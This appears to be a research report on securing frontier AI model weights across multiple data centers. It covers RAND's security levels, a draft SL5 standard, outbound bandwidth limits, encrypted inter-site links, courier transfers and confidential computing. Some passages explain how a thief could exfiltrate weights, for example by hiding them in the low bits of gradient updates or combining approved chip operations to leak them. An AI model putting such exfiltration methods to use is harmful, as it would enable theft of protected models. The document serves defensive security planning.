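The rows shouldn't be added up, because reinforcement learning happens after pre-training and can reuse the same chips. The evaluation row rises from three to four because the remote site stores the original checkpoint as well as the two sets of files made from it. Copies that serve customers would be additional.

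If the developer pre-trains at two sites with data parallelism, only the copies in the first row are unavoidable. The developer could keep the others at site A, but recovery would be slower, there would be no backup at a second location, and fewer chips would be available for pre-training or reinforcement learning. Moving them to site B would add copies there, but B already holds the complete model, so two sites would still have a complete copy.

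More sites hold the complete model when a developer stores checkpoints, runs evaluations or does reinforcement learning outside the pre-training sites. Suppose a developer pre-trains at one site, evaluates the model at a second, generates rollouts at two more and sends the updates through cloud storage at a fifth. Five sites then hold the complete model, compared with two for a developer who pre-trains across two sites and does everything else there.

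## What do plans to protect weights at a few hardened sites require?

The main plans require a developer to keep the weights on a few tightly controlled systems with very few ways out. None of them sets a maximum number of sites. RAND advises limiting systems, people and connections, and it treats copying the weights to a new data center as a normal event that needs approval. The draft standard for Security Level 5 (SL5) comes closest to limiting sites because it confines each protected group of machines to one facility, but a developer may have several such groups.

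### RAND's five security levels

RAND defined each level by the attackers it should stop, then used interviews with about 30 security and AI experts to list the minimum measures for reaching it. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below. An independent layer is a defense that should hold even if all the others fail.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Independent layers | What it adds about copies of the weights |
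|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | None specified | Sensitive data stays on the company's own systems and cloud accounts |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate-effort attacks | None specified | Only servers hold weights, and the company monitors all copies |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | 2 | A small number of centrally managed locations |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | 4 | Physically separate setups with slow, controlled connections |
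| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 8 | A completely isolated network or special tamper-proof devices |

The top two security levels, SL4 and SL5, differ in how much effort the attacking state makes. SL4 is meant to stop operations that a state can carry out more than 100 times a year, while SL5 is meant to stop the few that the most capable states consider most important. Thiergart and colleagues describe an SL5 operation as comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

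RAND offers these lists as benchmarks, not as a certifiable standard. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation.

#### Does RAND limit systems, copies or sites?

At SL2, RAND recommends centralizing all copies of the weights on a limited number of monitored systems with controlled access. RAND calls this a prerequisite for many other forms of security, since a company can't guard or monitor a copy it doesn't know about. SL2 also requires the company either to block unapproved copies or to search its network for them regularly. These measures restrict which servers can hold the weights, but the approved servers could be in different cities.

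At SL3, RAND asks for a small number of centrally managed "locations". It doesn't define the word, but its examples are separate copies for training, research and serving customers, so RAND seems to mean places in a computer system rather than buildings. Employees can't create another copy on their own, and a full copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive. RAND gives setting up a new data center as one reason for making a full copy.

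RAND's SL3 allows at most 20 people to make copies of the weights, 50 to work with them directly on an isolated network, and 100 to run their own programs on them through a connection that limits how much data comes out. Everyone else uses simpler interfaces, such as one that accepts text and returns text.

A developer that trains, evaluates and generates rollouts at five sites could therefore satisfy the SL3 rule on locations if executives approved every copy. It could not give another company's service the weights, because RAND rules out third-party access at this level. Cursor's arrangement, in which Fireworks AI ran the rollout clusters, would probably fail SL3 for that reason. The developer could still rent machines from a cloud company if the network is dedicated to sensitive data.

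#### What levels 4 and 5 add

At SL4, weights stay in "protected setups" that are physically separate from everything else. A setup can be a single device or a whole data center, and RAND says there can be several, each with its own copy. The developer has to control every connection between a setup and the outside world. All external traffic passes through simple, specialized hardware that can't run arbitrary programs, and the connections are physically too slow to carry the weights out in a useful time. RAND suspects that ordinary cloud services can't meet these conditions.

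SL5 allows two ways to store the weights. The first is a completely isolated network, which RAND expects developers to use for training. Several people have to approve anything that leaves it, including paper documents, and no more than 50 GB may leave per month. Any storage device used to carry data out must have a capacity of less than a hundredth of the size of the weights. For the 2 TB example model, that limit is 20 GB, which allows a DVD but not a standard 25 GB Blu-ray disc.

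The second way is to use a new type of tamper-proof device, modeled on the hardware security modules that protect the most sensitive encryption keys. The device would run or fine-tune the model but have no function for releasing the weights. RAND expects developers to need many of these devices to serve customers, so this version of SL5 permits many copies of the weights. In 2024, RAND knew of no such device and considered SL5 unachievable.

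RAND doesn't specify whether one isolated network may connect several buildings. But it calls for almost all work on that network to be done locally and in person, which suits a single site better than a network that spans the country.

### The draft SL5 standard

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project, is turning RAND's highest security level, SL5, into detailed rules. Its participants include AI developers, data center operators, chip makers and security specialists. According to *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the project aims to make SL5 an option that US developers could activate within three to six months of choosing to. The project doesn't ask them to work at that level now.

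Thiergart and colleagues published version 0.1 of the draft for the group in March 2026. It covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chip designs, with the aim of making SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029. The contributors listed in its acknowledgments include security executives from OpenAI and Anthropic, though they don't necessarily endorse its contents.

Thiergart and colleagues designed the rules mainly for a company that is close to automating its own AI research. Such a company would get more value from using its best model internally than from selling access to it, so it could realistically cut the model off from the internet. The protected network has no parts the public can reach.

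The design places weight enclaves inside an outer zone called the SL5 network. The enclaves hold the protected weights and every system with direct access to them.

| | SL5 network | Weight enclave |
|---|---|---|
| What it is for | Research, offices and less sensitive models | Training, running and studying the protected models |
| Location | Can span distant facilities | One facility per enclave |
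| Connections | None to outside networks; encrypted links between its own facilities | A speed-limited connection to the SL5 network; no direct link to another enclave |
| Software | Can run unreviewed experiments in confined environments | Runs only tested and signed programs |
| Moving large amounts of data out | Over the encrypted links | On encrypted physical media |

#### The reasons for the rules

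The outer network has no external connections, so that an attacker on the internet has no direct path to it. RAND had concluded that standard products and practices can't protect an internet-connected system from a capable and determined state.

The network can span distant facilities so that people can work from places that don't hold the weights, such as an office in San Francisco. Each link between facilities needs at least two encryption devices in series, made by different suppliers, so that an attacker who finds a flaw in one still has to get past the other.

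The separate enclaves let the company apply the strictest rules to a small part of its systems. Researchers constantly try new programs, some written by AI models, and reviewing each one would slow the work down. These experiments therefore run outside the enclaves, without direct access to the weights. The company forbids even interactive programming inside the enclaves, because a programmer who can type commands there could copy the weights.

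Thiergart and colleagues give no separate reason for keeping each enclave in one facility, but their list of open questions suggests one. They are unsure whether anyone can secure a long-distance connection against a state, even with several encryption devices in series. The heaviest traffic in an AI system is between the chips that share a model, and the one-facility rule keeps that traffic inside one building or campus.

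The ban on direct links between enclaves has a similar effect. A link fast enough to synchronize two copies of a model would also be fast enough for an attacker to steal one, so it would defeat the limit on outgoing data. The rule on physical media applies only to transfers above the limit, so two enclaves could probably still exchange small amounts of data through the SL5 network.

The draft requires larger transfers to go by encrypted physical media. Guards can count, seal and escort drives, whereas an intruder on a network can copy data unnoticed. This rule is looser than RAND's SL5, under which the weights could leave the isolated network only inside a tamper-proof device that never releases them. Under the draft, a courier could carry a complete encrypted checkpoint to another enclave. But the sites could no longer exchange large updates at every training step, so Thiergart and colleagues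 concede that training across sites may be infeasible.

#### What each facility needs

Every place with access to the SL5 network must meet building rules based on those for US rooms that hold classified intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, usually without windows, and shielding blocks radio signals that might reveal what the computers are doing. People enter through a pair of interlocking doors that stops anyone from following an authorized person inside. Only staff with the highest of five clearance levels may enter without an escort, and two authorized people must be present at all times.

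Enclave racks also need their own radio shielding, and any cable that carries enclave traffic out of the hardened area has to run through protected conduits or other alarmed channels, even if the traffic is encrypted. The chips need security features that current products only partly provide, such as keeping the weights unreadable to the host machine and encrypting all traffic between chips. Developers have to ask chip makers for these features years in advance, because nobody can add them to a finished chip.

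A company can keep models below its capability threshold outside the enclaves, at any number of its facilities on the SL5 network.

### How an outbound bandwidth limit works

A bandwidth limit protects the weights by making theft slow. If the weights are much larger than the data that legitimately has to leave, a developer can connect the protected machines to the outside through a cable that is fast enough for that data but would take years to transmit the weights. An attacker who takes control of every computer inside still can't make the cable faster. The limit applies only to outgoing data, so training data can enter at full speed.

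RAND suggests limits as a share of the model's size, such as 1% per year for the flexible SL3 interface and 5% per year for everything that leaves an SL4 setup. The table applies RAND's limits to the example model. The last column uses RAND's cautious assumption that a thief may need only a tenth of the stored size, which is 200 GB for this model.

| Limit | Data out per year | Average speed | Time to take 2 TB | Time to take 200 GB |
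|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of 2 TB per year (SL3 interface) | 20 GB | 5 kbit/s | 100 years | 10 years |
| 5% of 2 TB per year (SL4) | 100 GB | 25 kbit/s | 20 years | 2 years |
| 5% of 200 GB per year (SL4, with the cautious assumption) | 10 GB | 2.5 kbit/s | 200 years | 20 years |
| 50 GB per month (SL5 isolated network) | 600 GB | 152 kbit/s | 3.3 years | 4 months |

In the second row, a limit that seems to give 20 years of protection might give only two. The developer can avoid this by making the cautious assumption and calculating the limit from the smaller size, as in the third row.

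The SL5 figure looks loose for this model because it is a fixed amount, better suited to larger models. But it covers everything that leaves, including discs and paper, and several people must approve each removal. The SL4 limit on continuous connections also applies at SL5.

Thiergart and colleagues want each company to set the exact threshold according to the size of its model and the attackers it expects. They require hardware to enforce the threshold, so that it holds even if nobody detects the theft. They also say the method works only if the model is much larger than the output that crosses the boundary. A very small but dangerous model would need other protection.

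#### The cost to normal use

One of the most heated disputes among RAND's experts was whether such limits are practical. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought they were ineffective and would seriously harm legitimate use.

The critics seem to be right about popular products. A setup limited to 25 kbit/s could send out roughly 800 tokens of text per second, at about four bytes per token, which is enough for 16 people at a time if each receives 50 tokens per second. A developer serving millions of customers would need either a far higher limit or something like RAND's tamper-proof devices.

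A company that uses its model internally has more options. Thiergart and colleagues suggest keeping data-heavy systems inside the enclave, removing the model's intermediate reasoning before its answers leave, and sending out only summaries of results. The protected model could also write high-level plans for experiments that less capable models outside would carry out.

#### Several copies behind separate limits

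RAND's wording appears to apply the limit to each protected setup, not to the company as a whole. If a developer had four setups with identical copies of the weights and allowed each to release 100 GB per year, a thief inside all four could take a different part of the model from each. At a combined 400 GB per year, the thief would have 200 GB in six months instead of two years.

Breaking into four setups is harder than breaking into one, and a developer could prevent the problem by dividing a single allowance among them. But each setup would then have only a quarter of the bandwidth for legitimate work. Developers therefore have a reason to keep the number of copies small, even though the plans don't set a maximum.

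### What developers and the US government have promised

AI companies publish frameworks that link a model's abilities to the safety measures it needs. In 2024, RAND cited Anthropic's and OpenAI's as examples and found that such frameworks had not yet defined concrete security plans.

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo reached a similar verdict on later versions. He is the first author of RAND's study, so he was judging the companies against his own benchmarks. He reported that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 protection for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. By RAND's definition, SL2 doesn't protect against criminal syndicates or insiders. He also wrote that OpenAI committed to no concrete security measures, even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely.

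Nevo was discussing version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework and version 2 of OpenAI's, and both companies may have changed their commitments since. Neither commitment, as he describes it, limits the number of sites. A company that follows RAND's SL2 would keep its copies of the weights on a limited number of systems, but those systems could be in any number of data centers. The registry in the European Union's code of practice would show how many sites there are but would not necessarily restrict them.

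Nevo's plan gives the US government a large role. He proposes that the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) work with the Departments of Defense and Energy to study whether an SL5 data center is feasible, and that it help write guidelines on access to weights.

After the study, the government would build small pilot facilities that run models but don't train them, partly to take in models whose dangerous abilities became apparent only after training. A facility would protect its own copy of a model, but the developer would still have to find and erase the copies at every site where it had trained, tested or stored the model.

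The last step would be full-scale SL5 data centers that the government owns and runs with private partners, much like the US national laboratories. Nevo estimates they would cost tens of billions of dollars.

### Few sites or few ways out?

The plans differ in how much they depend on having few sites.

| Plan | Limit on the number of sites | What the protection mainly depends on |
|---|---|---|
| RAND SL2 | None | Knowing where every copy is |
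| RAND SL3 | None, but executives approve each new copy | Few people with access, and restricted interfaces |
| RAND SL4 | None | Few and slow connections out of each setup |
| RAND SL5, isolated network | None stated | Isolation, with most work done in person |
| RAND SL5, tamper-proof devices | None | The device itself, wherever it is |
| Draft SL5 standard | None, but each enclave has to be in one facility | Slow connections out of each enclave, and hardened buildings |
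| Nevo's government data centers | None stated, but the cost would keep the number small | Hardened, government-owned buildings |

Only Nevo's data centers really depend on having few sites, because they are expensive. RAND's tamper-proof devices depend on it least, because a thief who entered the building would still have to get past the device. The other plans rely on controlling access, so a developer could in principle use the same protection at a second or third site.

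Limits on how many people can have access would make that difficult. If the draft's rule that two authorized people always be present applies around the clock, each site needs at least nine people working 40 hours a week. They would need the highest clearance, which the draft reserves for people entrusted with the weights. Some of RAND's experts argued that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access is cut to the low tens. If a company set the limit at 30, staffing three sites would take 27 of those places before any researcher had access. Other experts thought such a drastic cut was unnecessary, and a developer who agreed with them could staff more sites.

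## Can training across sites meet those requirements?

Training one model over a network link between distant sites breaks the rules of the draft SL5 standard, even if the sites synchronize only occasionally. Thiergart and colleagues expect that such training may be infeasible under their rules or may need methods very different from today's. The draft would let the sites exchange updates on encrypted drives, but nobody has shown publicly that a large model trains well that way. The only option that fits the draft without new research is to train at one site and give the other sites work that doesn't involve the weights.

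One of the draft's three main open questions is whether anyone can secure a long-distance connection against a state attacker, even with several approved encryption devices in series. If nobody can, large transfers will have to go by physical media, which would severely limit training across sites or rule it out. Thiergart and colleagues asked for security analysis of long-distance links and ideas for training with physical media, and say that new evidence may change the requirements.

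### How large the gap is

The draft doesn't set a number for the outbound bandwidth limit. A generous limit for the example model would allow one 2 TB copy of the weights to leave per year. That is 16 trillion bits over 31.5 million seconds, or about 0.5 Mbit/s. RAND's limit for an SL4 setup is one-twentieth of that.

The table compares this limit with the traffic between two training sites, assuming ten-second steps. The last two columns show how quickly a thief could copy the weights over a link of each speed. The 200 GB column uses RAND's cautious assumption that a thief may need only a tenth of the stored size.

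| What the link allows | Speed each way | Multiple of the limit | Time to take 2 TB | Time to take 200 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One copy per year | 0.5 Mbit/s | 1 | 1 year | 5 weeks |
| Synchronization every 500 steps, 4 bits per weight | 0.8 Gbit/s | 1,600 | 5.6 hours | 33 minutes |
| Synchronization every 500 steps, 16 bits per weight | 3.2 Gbit/s | 6,000 | 83 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Synchronization every 24 steps, 4 bits per weight | 17 Gbit/s | 33,000 | 16 minutes | 1.6 minutes |
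| Lockstep, 16 bits per weight | 1.6 Tbit/s | 3 million | 10 seconds | 1 second |

Better compression is unlikely to close the gap. An update contains one number for every weight, so a limit that lets one copy of the weights out per year also allows one full update per year. If the sites compress their updates to 4 bits per weight, they can exchange four updates per year, but a thief can compress the weights to 4 bits too. The 1-bit updates that Shin and colleagues tested on a small model would allow about 16 exchanges per year, or about four during a 100-day run.

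A larger model doesn't help either, because the updates grow with the model. Between training sites, bandwidth limits therefore lose their usual advantage of protecting large models better than small ones. If an update is c times the size of the weights and the sites exchange one every T seconds, a thief copying data at that rate can take a fraction f of the weights in f × T / c seconds. With 16-bit updates every 5,000 seconds, c is 1, and a thief who needs a tenth of the weights gets them in 500 seconds.

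### Why a limit can't tell updates from theft

A bandwidth limit works only if the model is much larger than the data that has to leave, and training across sites doesn't meet that condition.

An update for the example model and a copy of its weights are both lists of a trillion numbers, and both look random once encrypted, so a device that only counts bytes can't tell them apart. If the link between two sites runs at 3.2 Gbit/s and 5% of its capacity is unused, an intruder could use that 5% to send out the whole model in 28 hours.

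An intruder could also hide the weights inside the updates without changing the volume of traffic. Replacing the last of the 16 bits in each gradient changes its value by less than 1%, which would probably not disrupt training. In lockstep training, this would move 125 GB per step and the whole model in 16 steps, or less than three minutes. The intruder would still have to collect the data from the link or the other site, so encryption and the other site's defenses would still matter. But the bandwidth limit, which is meant to protect the weights even if every other defense fails, would not stop this theft.

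A smarter device could check the contents. The research organization MIRI studies interconnect limits as a way to check compliance with AI agreements. Its *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* describes a similar idea for models in use, in which a system records a server's inputs and outputs, and a second cluster repeats some of the work to confirm that the outputs are genuine.

For training, the second cluster would need the weights, the training data and software that produces exactly the same result each time. Google repeated calculations exactly to find faulty chips in the Gemini Ultra run, so exact repetition is realistic. But the check would detect a theft only after it had happened, and at the network speeds used for lockstep training, a thief could copy out the whole model in ten seconds.

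### Stretching one protected zone across an encrypted link

A developer could treat two sites and the cable between them as a single weight enclave. The bandwidth limit would then apply only to data leaving the enclave, so it would not restrict how often the sites synchronize. The draft would have to drop its rule that each enclave stays in one facility. It already allows long-distance links in the outer SL5 network, with each link protected by two encryption devices from different suppliers.

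The *Multi-Site Connectivity Capability Package* (2018), from the US National Security Agency (NSA), is a precedent for trusting such links with secrets. It describes how to connect classified sites, even across the public internet. One device encrypts every packet of data, a second encrypts the result, and two devices at the other end reverse the process. The devices for the two layers must come from different manufacturers, unless NSA accepts two products from one manufacturer as independent. They must also run different operating systems, not just different versions of the same one. Separate workstations manage the two layers, so an attacker who takes over one workstation still has to break into the other.

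#### Can the equipment keep up?

Encryption equipment is fast enough for occasional synchronization and, with many devices in parallel, for lockstep training. It is harder to find two suppliers with the right approvals at the highest speeds.

The draft sets Level 3 of FIPS 140-3, a US standard for encryption products, as the minimum for links in the outer network. Broadly, Level 2 requires tampering to leave visible traces, while Level 3 also requires the device to respond, for example by erasing its keys. Senetas encryptors meet Level 3 at speeds of up to 100 Gbit/s, according to a copy of their product certificate (sec-certs, *CN Series Encryptors*). The certificate is interim and runs until November 5, 2026, but NIST, the US standards agency, also lists the series among products under test.

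Faster commercial equipment is approved at a lower level. NIST's *Certificate #4913* (2024) covers a modem from the network company Ciena that encrypts up to 800 Gbit/s per line and 6.4 Tbit/s in total, but only at Level 2. Paulina Gomez of Ciena describes a successor, also citing Level 2, that encrypts 1.6 Tbit/s, which is enough for the example model's lockstep traffic. The successor is listed as under test.

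A developer that works with the US government could use government encryption equipment instead. Viasat's *KG-142 Ethernet Data Encryptor (EDE-CIS)* describes a device with NSA's Type 1 certification, which covers top secret information. It handles about 100 Gbit/s each way (200 Gbit/s combined). General Dynamics Mission Systems' *TACLANE E-Series High Speed Encryption Solutions* advertises up to 800 Gbit/s each way from a unit that fills one rack slot. When NSA certified the 10 Gbit/s model, General Dynamics Mission Systems' *TACLANE ES-10 High Speed Ethernet Encryptor KG185A* (2023) announced that 100 and 400 Gbit/s modules would follow.

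The table shows how many devices must work in parallel in one layer at one end of the link. With two layers at each end, the total is four times as large.

| Equipment | Approval | Speed each way | 3.2 Gbit/s (every 500 steps) | 1.6 Tbit/s (lockstep) | 32 Tbit/s (lockstep, exchange in 5% of a step) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senetas CN series, fastest models | FIPS 140-3 Level 3 | 100 Gbit/s | 1 | 16 | 320 |
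| Viasat KG-142 | NSA Type 1 | 100 Gbit/s | 1 | 16 | 320 |
| General Dynamics TACLANE with two 400 Gbit/s modules | NSA certified a slower model in 2023 | 800 Gbit/s | 1 | 2 | 40 |
| Ciena WaveLogic 5 Extreme | FIPS 140-3 Level 2 | 800 Gbit/s | 1 | 2 | 40 |
| Ciena WaveLogic 6 Extreme | Under test | 1.6 Tbit/s | 1 | 1 | 20 |

Four devices are enough to synchronize every 500 steps. Lockstep training at 1.6 Tbit/s would need 64 of the 100 Gbit/s devices, and a run that allowed only half a second per exchange would need 1,280. That is a lot of equipment, but it would cost little compared with the chips.

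Reliability may be a bigger problem than cost. A secure encryptor stops all traffic when it fails, so a single failure could halt a lockstep training run. Spare devices would help, but how to add them safely is another open question in the draft.

#### Objections to the stretched zone

Encryption protects data on the cable between sites, but it does not protect the computers at either end. An intruder who controls machines at one site could attack the other through the encrypted link. The combined zone would therefore be only as secure as the weaker site.

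The intruder could also try to signal to an accomplice who watches the cable. A program inside the zone could vary the size or timing of the updates, and encryption doesn't hide either. This risk is manageable because sending 2 TB at 1,000 bits per second would take about 500 years, and the Senetas devices have a mode that removes patterns from the traffic.

A state could record the traffic and wait for better ways to decrypt it. Gomez warns that attackers already collect encrypted data, hoping that quantum computers will one day break it, and Ciena sells protection against such attacks. The danger is probably smaller for model weights than for diplomatic secrets, because a model may be outdated by the time anyone can decrypt the weights.

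The most practical obstacle is the draft's rule that enclave traffic outside the hardened area must run through protected conduits or alarmed channels. Thiergart and colleagues describe this as a measure for nearby connections, and it makes sense between two buildings on a campus. Between the Fairwater sites, it would mean protecting about 700 miles of cable. An enclave that spans distant sites would therefore need a second exception to the draft, which a developer could justify only if the encryption were strong enough without the conduit. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether it is, and they leave open whether Level 3 equipment is enough against a state or the stronger Type 1 is needed.

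### Sending updates by courier

The draft already allows large transfers on encrypted physical media, so two enclaves could exchange updates by courier. Thiergart and colleagues mention a speculative example in which several sites run reinforcement learning and exchange gradients once a day on physical media.

An update for the example model takes up 2 TB, which fits on a single drive, and a fast drive can write it in about seven minutes, so the amount of data is manageable. The time between exchanges is the problem, because with ten-second steps each site would train for 8,640 steps before it received anything from the other.

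| Schedule | Steps between exchanges | Exchanges in 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| The original DiLoCo setting (every 83 minutes) | 500 | 1,728 |
| Pre-training, courier twice a day | 4,320 | 200 |
| Pre-training, courier once a day | 8,640 | 100 |
| Reinforcement learning with an update every 10 minutes, courier once a day | 144 | 100 |

A daily exchange during pre-training goes far beyond the evidence. DiLoCo's small models got slightly worse when the interval grew to 1,000 steps, and a daily exchange would mean an interval of 8,640 steps, almost nine times as long. This might work, because occasional synchronization has worked better with larger models. But the resulting model might also be hardly better than one trained at a single site, and the second site's chips would then be wasted.

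Transporting the drives 700 miles by road adds another delay of about 11 hours, enough time for roughly 4,000 training steps. Meanwhile, the sites would either sit idle or keep training and apply each other's updates thousands of steps late. Flying the drives would shorten the delay but not remove it.

Couriers would work much better between nearby sites. Three of the Google campuses on SemiAnalysis's map are about 15 miles from each other, so a driver could carry an update between them in half an hour. The sites could then exchange updates every 83 minutes, matching the original DiLoCo setting, without a network link. But sites that close together may depend on the same power grid, which would remove part of the reason for having two.

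Reinforcement learning is a better fit because its steps are much longer. If the trainer updates the weights every ten minutes, a day contains only 144 updates, fewer than the 500 steps DiLoCo takes between synchronizations. That may be why Thiergart and colleagues chose it as their example. But the evidence on occasional synchronization comes from pre-training, so averaging two sites' weights after a day of separate reinforcement learning may not work. The developer could instead keep the trainer at one site and send a fresh copy of the weights to the other every day. The rollout groups there would use weights up to 144 updates old, whereas Cursor refreshed its remote clusters after every step.

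The drives are easier to guard than a cable, because someone will notice if one goes missing. A thief who takes one gets a single encrypted update, which is useless without the key and an earlier copy of the weights. But moving two drives a day means 200 journeys in a 100-day run, and people have to do the same checks correctly every time. An intruder who controlled the software that writes the drives could also write other data to them.

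RAND's version of SL5 wouldn't allow training across sites. Its limits of 50 GB per month and 20 GB per storage device are far below the 2 TB that each site would have to send every day.

### Keeping weights encrypted outside the chip

Confidential computing is a set of chip features that keep data encrypted everywhere except inside the processor. The weights arrive encrypted, the chip decrypts them for its calculations, and it encrypts the results before the host machine can read them. Before the developer sends a key to a distant site, each chip there can prove its identity and show that it runs approved firmware, a process called remote attestation.

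If confidential computing worked perfectly, a second site would add far less risk, because the developer wouldn't have to trust the site's administrators, its host machines or the network between the sites. A chip at site A could encrypt its part of an update so that only chips at site B could read it. An intruder who controlled every other machine would see only encrypted data.

Current chips fall short of this in ways that matter most when the attacker is a state. According to Thiergart and colleagues, memory protection and code checking on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depend on a secure area in the host's main processor, not on the AI chip itself. Manufacturers also exclude physical attacks from the threats their commercial products are meant to withstand, but physical access is one of the main things a thief gains by getting into a second site.

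Current chips also have no defense against composition attacks. In these, an intruder who can run only approved operations combines them in an order that leaks the weights. The draft gives two possible solutions:

1. A research design for Huawei's Ascend chips, *Ascend-CC*, removes the main processor from the list of things the user must trust. The AI chip controls its own memory, and its firmware verifies the order of the tasks.
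2. The developer merges the approved operations into larger programs and checks that none of them can leak data, alone or in combination. This doesn't need the manufacturer's help, but it makes the developer's software more complicated.

Both need more work. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether either is practical for training, or whether suitable chips will be available in time.

Even good chips wouldn't protect against mistakes in the software around them. NVIDIA's *IP Protection Security Architecture with FLARE and Confidential Computing*, documentation for a tool that trains models across separate organizations, lists ways a model can still leak from a remote site. Attackers may gain direct access to the protected environment or change the program inside it, and a checkpoint may leak from storage.

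With confidential computing, encrypted updates are also safe only if the chips, their firmware and the training program all work as intended. The slow cable it replaces limits theft even if every program inside the enclave is malicious. RAND's tamper-proof devices are stricter because they never release the weights. But a device used for training across sites would have to release updates, which can reveal the model, so these devices are better suited to running a model at many sites than to training one across them.

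### Giving the second site less

#### Half of the model

Splitting the model's layers between two sites reduces the damage from a break-in at one of them, but it exceeds the bandwidth limit. With ten-second steps, the activations of a model like DeepSeek-V3 would need roughly 0.7 Tbit/s in each direction, still 1.4 million times the limit.

Half of a model may also be enough for a thief, so the developer would probably have to protect both sites as weight enclaves, which the draft forbids linking directly. The developer would have to bring the halves together somewhere for every test of the whole model. Splitting the model is therefore a useful extra precaution at lower security levels but doesn't get a developer to SL5.

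#### Only the early part of training

The draft requires enclaves only for models that pass the developer's capability thresholds. A developer could pre-train across two sites until the model approached a threshold, then erase the model from one site and finish training at the other.

Suppose a run would take 100 days at two equal sites or 200 days at one. If the developer moved everything to one site at the halfway point, the first half would take 50 days and the second half 100. The whole run would take 150 days, 50 fewer than using one site throughout.

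The plan depends on knowing in advance when the model will become dangerous. If the model crosses the threshold earlier than expected, the less protected site will already hold a dangerous model. A state could also steal the halfway checkpoint and finish the training itself. The plan is more convincing if the developer switches early, but then it saves less time.

#### Work without weights

The second site could join the draft's outer network and do only work that doesn't need access to the protected weights, such as preparing training data, training smaller models and running the programs that the protected model writes.

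The bandwidth limit is less of an obstacle here, because training data and test results can enter the enclave at full speed. Data leaving the enclave is limited to 0.5 Mbit/s, which is about 5.5 GB per day, or 1.4 billion tokens at four bytes each.

In reinforcement learning on programming tasks, for example, the model inside the enclave could write the programs while the second site ran and scored them. If each attempt sent 10,000 tokens out of the enclave, the limit would allow about 140,000 attempts per day. RAND's SL4 limit of 25 kbit/s would allow about 7,000. Both numbers would rise if only the finished program, and not the model's intermediate reasoning, left the enclave.

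This arrangement frees chips and power at the main site, but it doesn't allow a pre-training run larger than that site can support. The tasks that use the most computing power, including pre-training and generating rollouts, all need the weights.

### Accepting a lower security level

Developers can train across sites today if they aim for RAND's SL3 instead of SL4 or SL5. SL3 doesn't require a slow connection between data centers, so encrypted links on a dedicated network would be compatible with it as long as executives approve each copy of the weights.

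Developers at this level can still use bandwidth limits. MIRI reports that Anthropic uses them to protect its ASL-3 models, though ASL-3 is a category on Anthropic's own scale and doesn't correspond exactly to any of RAND's levels. A developer can use such a limit while training across sites if it restricts traffic leaving the company and exempts traffic between the company's own sites. The limit would stop a thief who tries to send the weights over the internet, but not one who has already reached the link between sites.

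The case for accepting SL3 is that SL5 may not be possible before 2028 or 2029, so a developer who gave up distributed training now would slow down for a standard it can't yet meet.

The argument against training at SL3 is that it doesn't protect against intelligence agencies, which have strong reasons to want the most capable models. Moving the finished model to a better-protected site doesn't solve this, because a state could already have stolen the weights during training from the least secure site that held a capable copy.

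Choosing SL3 now may also make SL5 harder to reach later. A company that spends the next few years building medium-sized sites with fast links between them may not have a single campus large enough for its biggest run when it needs SL5. In the draft's scenario, the company needs SL5 when it is close to automating its AI research, which is also when it will want the most computing power.

### Which combinations are compatible today?

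The table shows which training methods the rules allow at each level, assuming that each site is a separate protected setup or enclave. For SL5, "allowed" means only that the rules permit the method, because the necessary chips don't exist yet.

| Training method | RAND SL3 | RAND SL4 | RAND SL5, isolated network | Draft SL5 standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lockstep at one site | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
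| Lockstep at two sites | Allowed if executives approve the copies | Not allowed, link too fast | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Occasional synchronization over a network | Allowed if executives approve the copies | Not allowed, link too fast | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Half of the model at each site | Allowed | Not allowed, link too fast | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Daily exchange by courier | Allowed, but quality untested | Unclear, and quality untested | Not allowed, drives too large | Allowed, but quality untested |
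| Training at one site, work without weights at the other | Allowed | Allowed within the bandwidth limit | Allowed if no more than 50 GB leaves per month | Allowed within the bandwidth limit |

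## How much does each added site raise the risk of theft?

Each added site raises the risk, but nobody has measured by how much. If all the risk came from break-ins at the sites, a second site would almost double it. But many attacks go through software or stolen passwords, and a thief who gets in that way may reach the weights at every site. The added risk matters most for unreleased models, because a released model usually runs in many more places than the sites that trained it.

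### Which attack routes multiply with sites

RAND groups 38 ways of stealing weights into nine categories. It doesn't sort them by whether the risk they pose grows with the number of sites, but its descriptions let us sort them roughly that way.

| RAND's category | Routes | Does another site add risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code | 4 | Mostly not | Sites usually run the same software, so one flaw works everywhere |
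| Stolen or guessed credentials | 4 | Mostly not | One administrator's login can open every site |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Mostly not | Sites usually share that system |
| Attacks specific to AI | 5 | Mostly not | They exploit shared AI software or the model's answers |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Partly | Each site adds chances for a wrong setting or a forgotten copy |
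| Supply chain | 3 | Partly | Each site adds builders and deliveries, but a flaw in a code library reaches all sites |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Partly | Each site adds staff to bribe or threaten, but pressure on the company's leaders doesn't depend on sites |
| Unusual access to data or networks | 3 | Mostly | Each site adds cables to tap and machines whose signals leak information |
| Physical access | 7 | Mostly | Each site adds a building to enter |

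By this sorting, 17 routes hardly depend on the number of sites, 10 mostly do and 11 are mixed. The counts don't measure the danger, because thieves use some routes far more often than others. RAND cites a database of more than 20,000 reported US data breaches, of which almost 12% involved a physical element. AI policy researcher Miles Brundage similarly writes in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, an essay on protecting AI systems from theft, that attackers typically exploit software or "hack" people instead of breaking into a deep vault.

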